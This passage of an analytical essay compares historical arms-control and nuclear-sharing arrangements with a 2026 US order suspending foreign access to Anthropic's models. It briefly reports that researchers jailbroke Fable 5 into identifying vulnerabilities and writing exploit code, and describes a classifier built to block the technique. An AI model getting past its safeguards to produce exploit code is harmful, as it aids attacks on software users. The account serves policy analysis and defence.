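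American officials had other concerns, which may have been sincere but were all reasons to give Britain less. The UN Charter requires members to register their agreements, and officials feared that publishing a new nuclear deal with Britain would damage the talks on international control. They also worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack.

Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor. It classed information about making and using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material for power as "restricted data". Anyone who passed such data to a foreign country with intent to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment. The Act also prohibited exchanges of information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective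 international safeguards existed. Only international arrangements made after its enactment could override the Act, so the wartime promises could not.

The Act made no exception for allies. British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Most members of Congress did not know what Roosevelt had promised, because the executive had kept the agreements secret. Secrecy had made the 1943 bargain possible, but it also left the bargain without support in Congress, which had the power to end it. When Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy learned in May 1947 that Britain had a veto over the American bomb, its members were furious.

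Britain still had some leverage through uranium. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain accumulated more than it needed, while the American programme ran short. In the earlier formula, the ore raised *L*, what Washington would lose by abandoning its partner. American negotiators returned in November 1947 to seek the British stockpile and a larger share of ore from the Belgian Congo.

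The resulting modus vivendi of January 1948 ended the Quebec Agreement and with it Britain's veto, a strong right that Britain could not enforce. The United States also obtained most of the available ore. In return, Britain received information in nine agreed areas, a small benefit but one it could at least observe. Arneson concedes that Washington was more restrictive in practice than London wanted.

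### From Britain's own bomb to the agreement of 1958

Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952, after Churchill had returned to power. The McMahon Act probably hardened a decision that British leaders were likely to make anyway. By the spring of 1946, before the Act passed, Britain had already announced that it would build large plutonium reactors, partly for possible military use. British leaders also wanted their country to remain a great power, and they had seen America retreat from Europe after the First World War.

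Congress gradually allowed nuclear sharing again. In October 1951 it passed Public Law 235, which allowed some restricted data to go to other nations, subject to restrictions, a determination by the president and notice to the Joint Committee. The larger change came in July 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957 and Britain tested its first hydrogen bomb a month later. Congress amended the law again, and the American and British governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, under which they still exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

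The 1958 law reserved the most sensitive help for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified. This rule limited the harm from sharing, because a country that could already build a bomb had fewer dangerous things left to learn. It also gave other allies a reason to build a weapon first, so that they could gain access. France tested one in 1960, though it had several motives.

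The new arrangement had a stronger basis than Roosevelt's promise because Congress had approved it, but Britain still depended on the United States. In 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, an air-launched missile that Britain had counted on to keep its bombers useful. The official reasons were cost and failed tests, but many in London suspected a plan to end the British deterrent. John F. Kennedy settled the crisis by selling Britain Polaris submarine missiles, which Britain could use alone if its supreme national interests were at stake. He later asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to investigate, and Neustadt found mainly that the two governments had repeatedly misread each other.

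### Who could fire NATO's nuclear weapons

Other NATO members had no nuclear weapons and were located where a nuclear war would probably begin. They feared that the United States might use nuclear weapons on their territory without asking them, but also that it might refuse to use them and let the Soviet army win. A device that reduced one fear could increase the other.

In Britain, the issue first arose with American bombers stationed at British airfields. Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950 after Truman hinted that he might use the bomb in Korea. Truman privately assured him about consultation but gave no written veto. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill agreed publicly that using the British bases in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". This applied only to bases in Britain, so American bombers could still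 take off from elsewhere.

Dual-key weapons gave the ally a physical veto over their launch. Between 1959 and 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles. A British officer's key began the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so neither country could fire a nuclear-armed Thor alone. The British public could be confident that the United States would not launch the missiles over Britain's objection, and Congress could be confident that the warheads remained in American custody.

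For bombs carried on allied aircraft, the second "key" was often just a guard. Members of the Joint Committee toured NATO bases in late 1960 and found allied fighters ready for take-off with American bombs attached, in some places guarded by a lone American sentry. An ally, or a few of its officers, could have overpowered the sentry. In 1962, Kennedy ordered electronic locks, the permissive action links described earlier, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. To arm a weapon, its crew needed a code that American authorities kept until the president released it.

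The locks made the American veto hard to defeat. They reassured Washington that neither an ally nor a rogue American officer could start a nuclear war, and they gave Moscow some assurance about West Germany. But the locks could only prevent a launch, and West German leaders who feared that the president would hesitate in a crisis had no device to make him send the code. If he sent it, the German government could keep its own pilots on the ground but could not stop American forces from using other weapons.

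American officials tried to meet that concern with the Multilateral Force. The version under discussion from 1963 would have had 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. Several countries would share the cost, and each ship's crew would come from at least three of them, so that no single government could seize a ship and use it. Negotiators never settled the full voting rule, but the American proposal kept a US veto.

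The American president's veto was the plan's main weakness. Germany and Italy would have paid for missiles that they could not fire without the president, who already had plenty. Serving in the crews would have put their people near the weapons but would not have eased the fear that the United States would hesitate to use them. Removing the veto would have created a new nuclear power in Europe, which Congress, the Soviet Union and many Europeans opposed. France rejected the scheme, Britain offered a rival one, and Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing for it in December 1964.

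NATO turned to consultation instead. In 1966 its members agreed to create the Nuclear Planning Group, where defence ministers would discuss deployments, targets and the conditions for using nuclear weapons. Seven ministers sat on it at first, with permanent places for the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy. The group has no power to launch or forbid a launch. NATO's 1969 guidelines called for giving special weight to the views of countries whose territory the weapons would be launched from or used on, if there was time to consult them.

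| Arrangement | Who had to act before a launch | Who could stop it | What it reassured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec Agreement, 1943–48 | The United States | Britain, on paper | Britain, about American use without its consent |
| American bombers in Britain, terms of 1952 | The United States | Britain, on paper and only for those bases | Britons, about an attack launched from their soil |
| Thor missiles, 1959–63 | A British and an American officer | Either government | Britain about American use; Congress about custody |
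| American bombs on allied aircraft | The US president and the allied crew | Either government, for those bombs | Hosts about use by their own forces; Washington and Moscow about seizure |
| Multilateral Force (proposed) | Mixed crews with American and allied approval | The United States; other vetoes unsettled | West Germany, about its status in the alliance |
| Nuclear Planning Group, since 1967 | No launch role | Nobody | Non-nuclear allies, about plans made without them |

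Consultation lasted when the Multilateral Force did not, although it looks like the weakest item in the table. Ministers who help to write the plans in peacetime learn how their ally thinks, and can object before a crisis leaves only minutes to decide. Consultation also left control of the weapons unchanged, which made it easier to reconcile with the NPT, then under negotiation. It is harder to judge how much influence the ministers had, because no nuclear war has tested the guidelines.

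### Euratom keeps its inspectors

Western European governments also disagreed with their allies about who should inspect civilian plants. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, under a treaty that took effect in 1958. Its own inspectors could check nuclear material in any member's civilian facilities. The United States accepted these safeguards for the material it supplied but kept the right to verify that they worked. The Soviet Union called this self-inspection because a group of allies was certifying its own members.

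The NPT turned the complaint into a legal problem, because it required non-nuclear parties to accept IAEA safeguards. Euratom governments did not want two sets of inspectors doing the same work. West German officials also feared industrial espionage. France, a nuclear power that had not signed the treaty, would avoid the IAEA inspections that its neighbours and commercial competitors had to accept.

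Euratom's non-nuclear members had leverage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have been much weaker without West Germany. They refused to ratify it until they had an acceptable agreement with the IAEA. The treaty let states conclude safeguards agreements "either individually or together with other States", so Euratom's members could negotiate as a group and keep their own system.

The two organisations signed a settlement in April 1973, and it took effect in 1977. It works in layers:

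1. Plant operators report their nuclear material to Euratom.
2. Euratom inspects the plants and passes accounting reports to the IAEA.
3. The IAEA checks Euratom's findings, normally during the same visits.
4. IAEA inspectors can also make independent measurements and observations, so they do not have to take Euratom's word.

Step 4 determined whether outsiders could believe the result. If the IAEA had merely read Euratom's reports, a Soviet official would have had to trust West Germany's allies. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium made in a foreign-supplied reactor, which gave suppliers another reason to insist on outside checks. The arrangement was costly, and inspectors duplicated one another's work for years. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share equipment and divide tasks, but each still reached its own conclusions.

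Euratom's case suggests that an ally can demand its own inspectors without wanting weaker inspection. Euratom's members wanted equal treatment, protection for their industries and some authority over the system that governed them. They got much of this and still accepted an outside check. To get these terms, however, they needed an established inspectorate and a treaty that others badly wanted them to join, and most excluded states had neither.

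### The order of 12 June 2026

Artificial intelligence gave the United States similar dominance, this time through private companies. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert.

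Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a government order to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it shut the models off for everyone.

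The stated trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model to which the order did not apply.

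Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* records that the Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce and notes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly confirmed the change.

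Most of these details come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak look minor. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and thought both extraordinarily strong. That supports Anthropic's account, but allied governments had no published government case to compare it with.

The legal basis was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons, and concludes that the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such "is-informed" letters about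 sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had never applied one to all foreigners.

The order reached Anthropic's own offices because export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software could lose the service even if no foreigner used it directly.

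Like the McMahon Act, the order restricted access by nationality and made no exception for allies. But Congress passed the Act, which lasted, with amendments, for years. Because the 2026 order was issued in a private letter, it was easier to reverse or repeat, and it ended in less than three weeks.

### What the allies asked for

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports, citing diplomatic sources, that delegates raised an exemption with Lutnick at the opening dinner. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, regain access to advanced American models. The diplomats expected no public statement.

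Giving access to a list of trusted partners would resemble the 1958 exception for Britain, since Washington would decide which allies were trustworthy. But the British exception rested on a statute and a formal agreement, while a trusted partner's access might depend on the same officials who had cut it off. Allies left off the list could also find their exclusion more insulting than a ban on everyone.

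The question remained open before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7–8 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that American agencies were testing Mythos for cyber defence and digital espionage, while only a few allies, including Britain, had initially been able to evaluate it. European officials wanted access because the same abilities would help attackers. On the eve of the summit, Stanciuc expected the allies to argue about the dispute in the corridors and barely mention it in the official discussions. NATO had a Nuclear Planning Group for American warheads but no equivalent body for settling this dispute.

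The European Union tried bargaining. In late June it joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI. Reiners writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (2026) that France dropped its objections after informal assurances that members need not copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. The EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, had mainly asked for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he received no guarantee, even an informal one.

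The request fits Vaynman's expectation that allies who begin to doubt each other will want to put their informal understandings in writing. The bargain resembles the modus vivendi of 1948, in which Britain gave up uranium in exchange for limited information. But Europe kept more of its leverage than Britain had, because it did not promise to restrict ASML's sales in line with American policy.

Canada and Europe also looked for alternatives. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded to the cut-off by calling on countries to "build out and diversify", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the largest AI companies, and the European Commission had presented measures to strengthen European AI. The Canadian firm Cohere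 had already bought the German company Aleph Alpha. By October, according to Reiners, the EU and Canada were looking to combine their bargaining power.

Some of these plans predate the order, so it cannot have caused them, but it gave their supporters a vivid example. It is harder to tell whether the alternatives can work. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice. Suppose a country faces a 5% yearly chance of a cut-off that would cost it 200. Its expected loss is 10 a year, so a national alternative that costs 30 a year is not worth buying. If five countries share the bill, each pays 6 a year, which is less than its expected loss.

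Another option is to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Reiners considers them comparable in performance and much cheaper to run, and worries that Europeans may find them irresistible just as they have become more cautious about Chinese technology. A government that downloads such a model is safe from an American shut-off, but it still has to decide whether to trust what the developer put into it.

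### Coercive power or a clumsy safety measure?

Reiners reads the order as a knee-jerk response to an alleged jailbreak, made with the only tool the administration had. He argues that Washington could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without ordering its most profitable companies to turn customers away. The details partly support him. The order affected American users and Anthropic's own staff as well as foreign governments, and it ended after the company changed the safeguard in question. None of these accounts describes a demand that allies had to meet.

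The measure was also poorly suited to its stated purpose. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows the prompt, so barring foreigners would have cut off a British security researcher but not an American criminal. This mismatch could be a sign of haste or of a pretext. Just Security suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had no better option than private, one-off directives.

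People who saw coercion often thought Anthropic was the target. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Donald Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, could not tell whether the June order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about security, and thought it absurd to allow chip exports to China while barring Britain from American models. The security researcher Peter Girnus replied, in effect, that Anthropic had advertised its product as a weapon and the government had believed it.

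The order and the later refusal of guarantees are better judged separately. A clumsy reaction to a jailbreak, perhaps made harsher by a grudge against the company, explains the events of 12 June at least as well as a plan to coerce Europe does. But a clumsy reaction doesn't explain why Viola later came home without even an informal promise. By then Washington had had time to think, knew what its allies feared, and chose to keep its options open. Reiners rejects the "kill switch" theory but thinks the United States wants its allies' loyalty while reserving the right to use its dominance.

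For an ally deciding what to build, the motive behind the first cut-off matters less than the ability to order another. Republican political philosophers such as Philip Pettit call this domination, a power to interfere at will that limits people's freedom even when its holder leaves them alone. Motive still affects the expected harm, because a mistaken shut-off may come at any time, while a coercive one would come during a dispute, when it would hurt the ally most. Reiners points out that a shut-off harms American companies, which should make both kinds rarer, but in June that harm did not deter the government from acting over a single report.

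The episode also weakens the entente proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, which relied on democracies to share the benefits of AI with their partners. The coalition's strongest member cut off every other democracy without apparent warning, under a law that gave them no hearing. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this was a failure of openness and accountability, regardless of the danger.

### Which nuclear devices have an AI counterpart?

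Most of the nuclear devices could be adapted to AI, but allies had very few of them in June 2026.

| Nuclear device | Possible AI counterpart | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consent right, as in the Quebec Agreement | A binding promise not to end an ally's access, or use a model in attacks from its territory, without its agreement | No such promise over access; the EU's request for guarantees failed |
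| Shared keys, as with Thor | A model on servers in the allied country, encrypted so that both governments must approve its use | No sign of one; Anthropic could shut off all users itself |
| Consultation, as in the Nuclear Planning Group | A standing body with agreed rules for suspending a dangerous model | Improvised talks at the G7 after the order |
| Own inspectors, as in Euratom | Public evaluators in allied countries with secure access to new models | Partial; Britain had tested Fable 5, and the EU was seeking access to Mythos |

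Shared keys are the hardest part of nuclear sharing to apply to AI. Requiring two keys makes a missile harder to fire, which is safe as long as nobody needs to fire it. In June, however, European users wanted to prevent one government from turning a service off, which would require two keys for the off switch. Applied strictly, that rule could keep a dangerous model running while allies argued. A compromise might let either government suspend a model for a few days but require both to agree to any extension. This would have shortened the June cut-off without preventing an emergency response.

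Physical custody also gives an ally more power over a model than over a warhead. An ally that holds a warhead without the code has one weapon it cannot use, but an ally that obtains a model's unencrypted files can make unlimited copies and remove the safeguards. The United States therefore has a security reason to keep control of the most capable models, as it did with plutonium technology in 1946. A lock on the servers would have to withstand an owner with plenty of time and skill.

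Consent rights and consultation need no new technology. As the Quebec Agreement showed, a leader's secret promise can be reinterpreted by a successor or overridden by a legislature that doesn't know it exists. An access guarantee in a public agreement, backed by an act of Congress as in 1958, would be harder to abandon. A planning group could agree beforehand on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify suspending access. Anthropic has begun drafting a severity scale with other companies, based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. But Anthropic's new commitments on early access and information sharing are to the US government, so allied governments would need their own place in the process.

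Inspection was the only mechanism that partly existed. Anthropic states that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Nothing in the company's account indicates that the British findings affected the American order, whose terms would have covered the British testers too. If allied evaluators had kept their access and had a right to see the Amazon report, they could have checked within days whether weaker models found the same flaws. Their governments would then have had independent evidence of how serious the danger was, instead of having to choose between a company's account and a letter they could not read.

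## Case studies of nuclear and conventional arms control that failed

Britain felt cheated over nuclear sharing, but its alliance with the United States survived. Rivals have weaker ties to sustain an agreement through a dispute. The failures described here, from 1922 to 2026, may have occurred because one side distrusted the other, verification was too weak to settle doubts about compliance, one party's goals changed, or opponents at home made the agreement too politically difficult to keep.

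### Naval limits without inspectors

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers, limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and stopped most construction for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended limits to smaller warships, but neither treaty provided for inspectors.

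Coe and Vaynman explain that spies and newspapers were enough because a battleship was huge, took years to build and usually stood in an open shipyard. Rivals would learn of a forbidden ship long before it could fight. The British Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns. Spies could not tell whether a ship was slightly too heavy, but the Admiralty thought that a small excess did not matter and that others would notice a large one.

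The Admiralty was too confident about guns. After the limits lapsed, Japan built the *Yamato* and *Musashi* behind screens. American naval intelligence knew that Japan was building large battleships but thought they had 16-inch guns, when the guns were actually about 18 inches. Had the treaty still been in force, spies would probably have detected such a breach without learning how serious it was.

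The Washington Naval Treaty ended because an internal struggle changed Japan's interests, not because of secret cheating. Many Japanese officers resented their country's six-to-ten ratio with Britain and the United States, and in 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had signed the London treaty over the naval staff's objections. As the military gained power, Japan's aims in China grew. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. By then the limits had held down spending on large warships for over a decade, although the signatories spent more on other weapons.

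### Britain refuses inspection

About sixty countries met in Geneva in February 1932 for the World Disarmament Conference, hoping to reduce armies and air forces as well as navies. Germany, which the Treaty of Versailles had disarmed in 1919, demanded the same rules as everyone else. France would not reduce its army unless it could be sure that Germany was not secretly rearming.

Spies could not provide that assurance, because a factory that built airliners could switch to bombers, and conscription gave a country a large reserve of trained men who looked like civilians. The United States had ruled out limits on military aircraft at the 1921–22 Washington conference because civilian aircraft could so easily be converted. Inspectors had done better in Germany, where Allied officers supervised disarmament until 1927. British and French officials thought this had worked, but they were partly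 wrong, since from the mid-1920s the German army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, where no Allied inspector could go.

France wanted permanent inspection, which would have applied to Britain too. The Admiralty objected in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had sunk to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaties of 1925 to help defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if inspectors revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

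In Coe and Vaynman's model, openness is dangerous because it can show an enemy how to win, but Britain worried mainly about showing a friendly state how little help to expect. The case also fits poorly with their expectation that inspection will be easier between two open societies. Britain had a free press and an elected parliament, but it still valued keeping a military secret more than a disarmament treaty.

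Coe and Vaynman write that British resistance to inspection "scuttled" the attempts at general disarmament, which seems too strong for the last stage. By October 1933, Britain, France and the United States had agreed on a plan under which the heavily armed countries would reduce their arms after several years of supervision. Adolf Hitler, who had become chancellor in January, rejected it and took Germany out of the disarmament conference and the League of Nations. The talks petered out in 1934. Britain's resistance may have wasted the year in which a German government might still have signed, but better inspection would not have changed Hitler's aims.

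### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission on atomic energy. An American group led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its most influential member, had to decide what the United States should propose. The group concluded that inspectors could not safely police national nuclear industries, because so much civilian equipment could also be used to make weapons. It wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to enrichment plants. States would be allowed to run only harmless facilities, under licence.

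Under this arrangement, an inspector would not have to judge what a government intended to do with a uranium plant, because any national plant would be a violation. The Authority would also spread its own plants among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have clear warning and would still have plants on theirs.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, added certain punishment for violators. On this subject the five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto, so that none could block its own punishment. The plan that Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 would have worked in roughly this order:

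1. States sign a treaty, and the Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and takes control of them.
2. It takes over the dangerous plants and begins inspections, while the United States releases technical information in stages.
3. When the controls are working, the United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the reverse. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

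Some people blamed Baruch's veto clause for the failure. Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state who had overseen the original report, thought the clause unnecessary, since a great power that broke the treaty could be punished only by war, whatever the voting rule. The clause was easy for Gromyko to attack, but he also objected to foreign ownership and inspection of Soviet industry, so dropping the clause would not have produced an agreement.

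The order of steps was a more serious obstacle, because each government wanted the other to accept the more dangerous period. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to show foreigners its mines and factories while the United States still had the only atomic bombs and could usually count on a majority in the UN. Gromyko's plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check a closed country. American officials also saw a risk in letting inspectors into the United States. In a 1951 report that Coe and Vaynman quote, the CIA warned of "sensitive disclosures by the US".

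Others doubt that either government wanted an agreement. Joseph Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks, and Baruch expected the American monopoly to last for years, so he had little reason to compromise. Stalin's decision is the strongest evidence because he made it before anyone had proposed the details that people later blamed for the failure. It makes success in 1946 unlikely on any terms, though the order of steps would have been a problem even if both governments had been sincere.

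### Iraq and the inspectors who spied

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to give up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. In return, the Council would lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

The inspectors destroyed large stocks of Iraq's chemical weapons. Iraq secretly destroyed other weapons in 1991 and kept such poor records that it could not later prove they were gone. It also hid most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995 after a family dispute. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though Coe and Vaynman note that it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

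The United States was meanwhile trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA put its own people on inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The sites inspectors most needed to see also mattered most for Saddam's safety. His palaces were big enough to hide a laboratory, and he also slept there. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes, also supplied his bodyguards. Nearly all the blocked visits involved sites of this kind. On tapes that American forces later captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

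Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. Weeks later, American newspapers reported the spying. The UN replaced UNSCOM, which had borrowed experts from governments, with a commission that employed its own staff.

Coe and Vaynman think that without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. This assumes that the United States would have rewarded Iraq for complying. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, and in 1998 Congress made removing Saddam official US policy. A government has little reason to comply, even with harmless inspections, if it expects its enemy to keep attacking it anyway.

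According to Coe and Vaynman, US intelligence concluded in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons, and based this almost entirely on presumption. Because Iraq had been good at hiding things, analysts were not surprised to find no direct evidence. An innocent country cannot clear itself if analysts remain just as suspicious after finding nothing.

The new inspectors entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found no active programme, though their head, Hans Blix, reported that Iraq had still not accounted for old stocks. The United States, Britain and other allies invaded in March 2003. An American-led search then found no stockpiles.

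The Iraq case damaged inspection led by democracies in two ways. First, any government that suspects inspectors of spying can now point to Iraq, where some inspectors did spy. Second, Iraq was invaded even though it had got rid of its weapons and admitted inspectors. Within weeks, North Korea's foreign ministry said that disarming through inspection leads to war instead of preventing it. North Korea had its own reasons to say so, but the argument is hard to rebut.

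The inspectors' cautious reports on Iraq's weapons proved more accurate than the American and British governments' claims. The episode is therefore a better argument for international inspectors with their own staff than against inspection itself. It also fits poorly with the theory that voters punish leaders for false claims, since George W. Bush won re-election in 2004 and Tony Blair in 2005, after their central claim about Iraq's weapons had been discredited.

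### Satellites, and the end of the ABM Treaty

As with the naval treaties, each side could check compliance with the first superpower agreements from outside the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman argue that improvements in satellites explain why talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972.

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend only two areas against missiles, later reduced to one. If neither could block a retaliatory strike, neither had reason to start a war or to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside could help guide a nationwide defence. In 1983, American satellites spotted a Soviet radar that broke this rule near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Soviet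 Union denied the violation until 1989 and then dismantled the radar.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002. According to Perkovich, American officials wanted to build defences against countries such as Iran and North Korea, and some hoped for a world in which defence would beat offence. Verification had worked and Russia was complying, so American interests and beliefs explain this failure. Russia responded the next day by abandoning START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles.

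### How the INF Treaty worked and how it ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It began as an offer that few expected Moscow to accept. Perkovich writes that Richard Perle, a Pentagon official, persuaded Reagan to propose a limit of zero in 1981 partly because Congress was more willing to pay for new weapons if the administration seemed interested in arms control.

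These missiles travelled on trucks and could hide from satellites, so a ban needed inspectors. The United States first demanded the right to go anywhere at any time. It then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right in American factories, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar, and decided that it could not accept its own proposal. On the Soviet side, political leaders concluded that their generals were mainly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. The two countries settled on narrower checks:

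1. Each side declared its missiles, launchers and bases, and inspectors counted them.
2. Inspectors watched the other side burn, blow up or crush the missiles.
3. They could return to declared sites at short notice to see that no missiles had come back.
4. They lived beside one missile factory in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the gates.

The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The Americans installed a scanner there that could tell the two apart without revealing the permitted missile's design. By June 1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty eliminated the whole class of weapons, but before destroying a missile, each side could remove its nuclear warhead and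 keep the material.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as scheduled. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, at a range the treaty prohibited. Russia denied this and displayed the missile's canister and launcher in 2019, but observers could not determine the missile's range from them. The United States kept much of its evidence secret to protect its sources. Its NATO allies accepted the finding in December 2018, and it left the treaty in August 2019.

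Weak verification after 2001 made the dispute harder to settle, but it does not explain why Russia wanted the missile. Perkovich suggests that Russia may have concluded that the treaty no longer matched the military balance, since China and other countries near Russia could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. The Trump administration also complained that China was free to build them, so by 2019 neither party was very committed to the treaty. Perkovich still treats the cheating as illegitimate, which seems right, since Russia could have withdrawn openly.

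### Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory at short notice and take photographs. Any member could get copies of the pictures. The United States had better images from its satellites, so the flights mattered most to smaller European countries.

The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. Several European allies shared the complaints but regretted the decision. The Trump administration also disregarded a law requiring it to notify Congress 120 days before beginning to withdraw. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share pictures from the flights with the United States. They did not, and Russia left in December 2021. The Russian restrictions were real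 but limited, and the allies were willing to tolerate them, so the American exit owed at least as much to politics in Washington as to the restrictions.

### New START runs out

Besides its cap on warheads, New START limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the covered warheads on it, which satellites can't do. These inspections ended before the treaty's limits did. As CISAC's *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START* recounts, both governments stopped inspections in 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, angry at American support for Ukraine, and Washington suspended its own part in verification that June. Both promised to stay within the treaty's limits.

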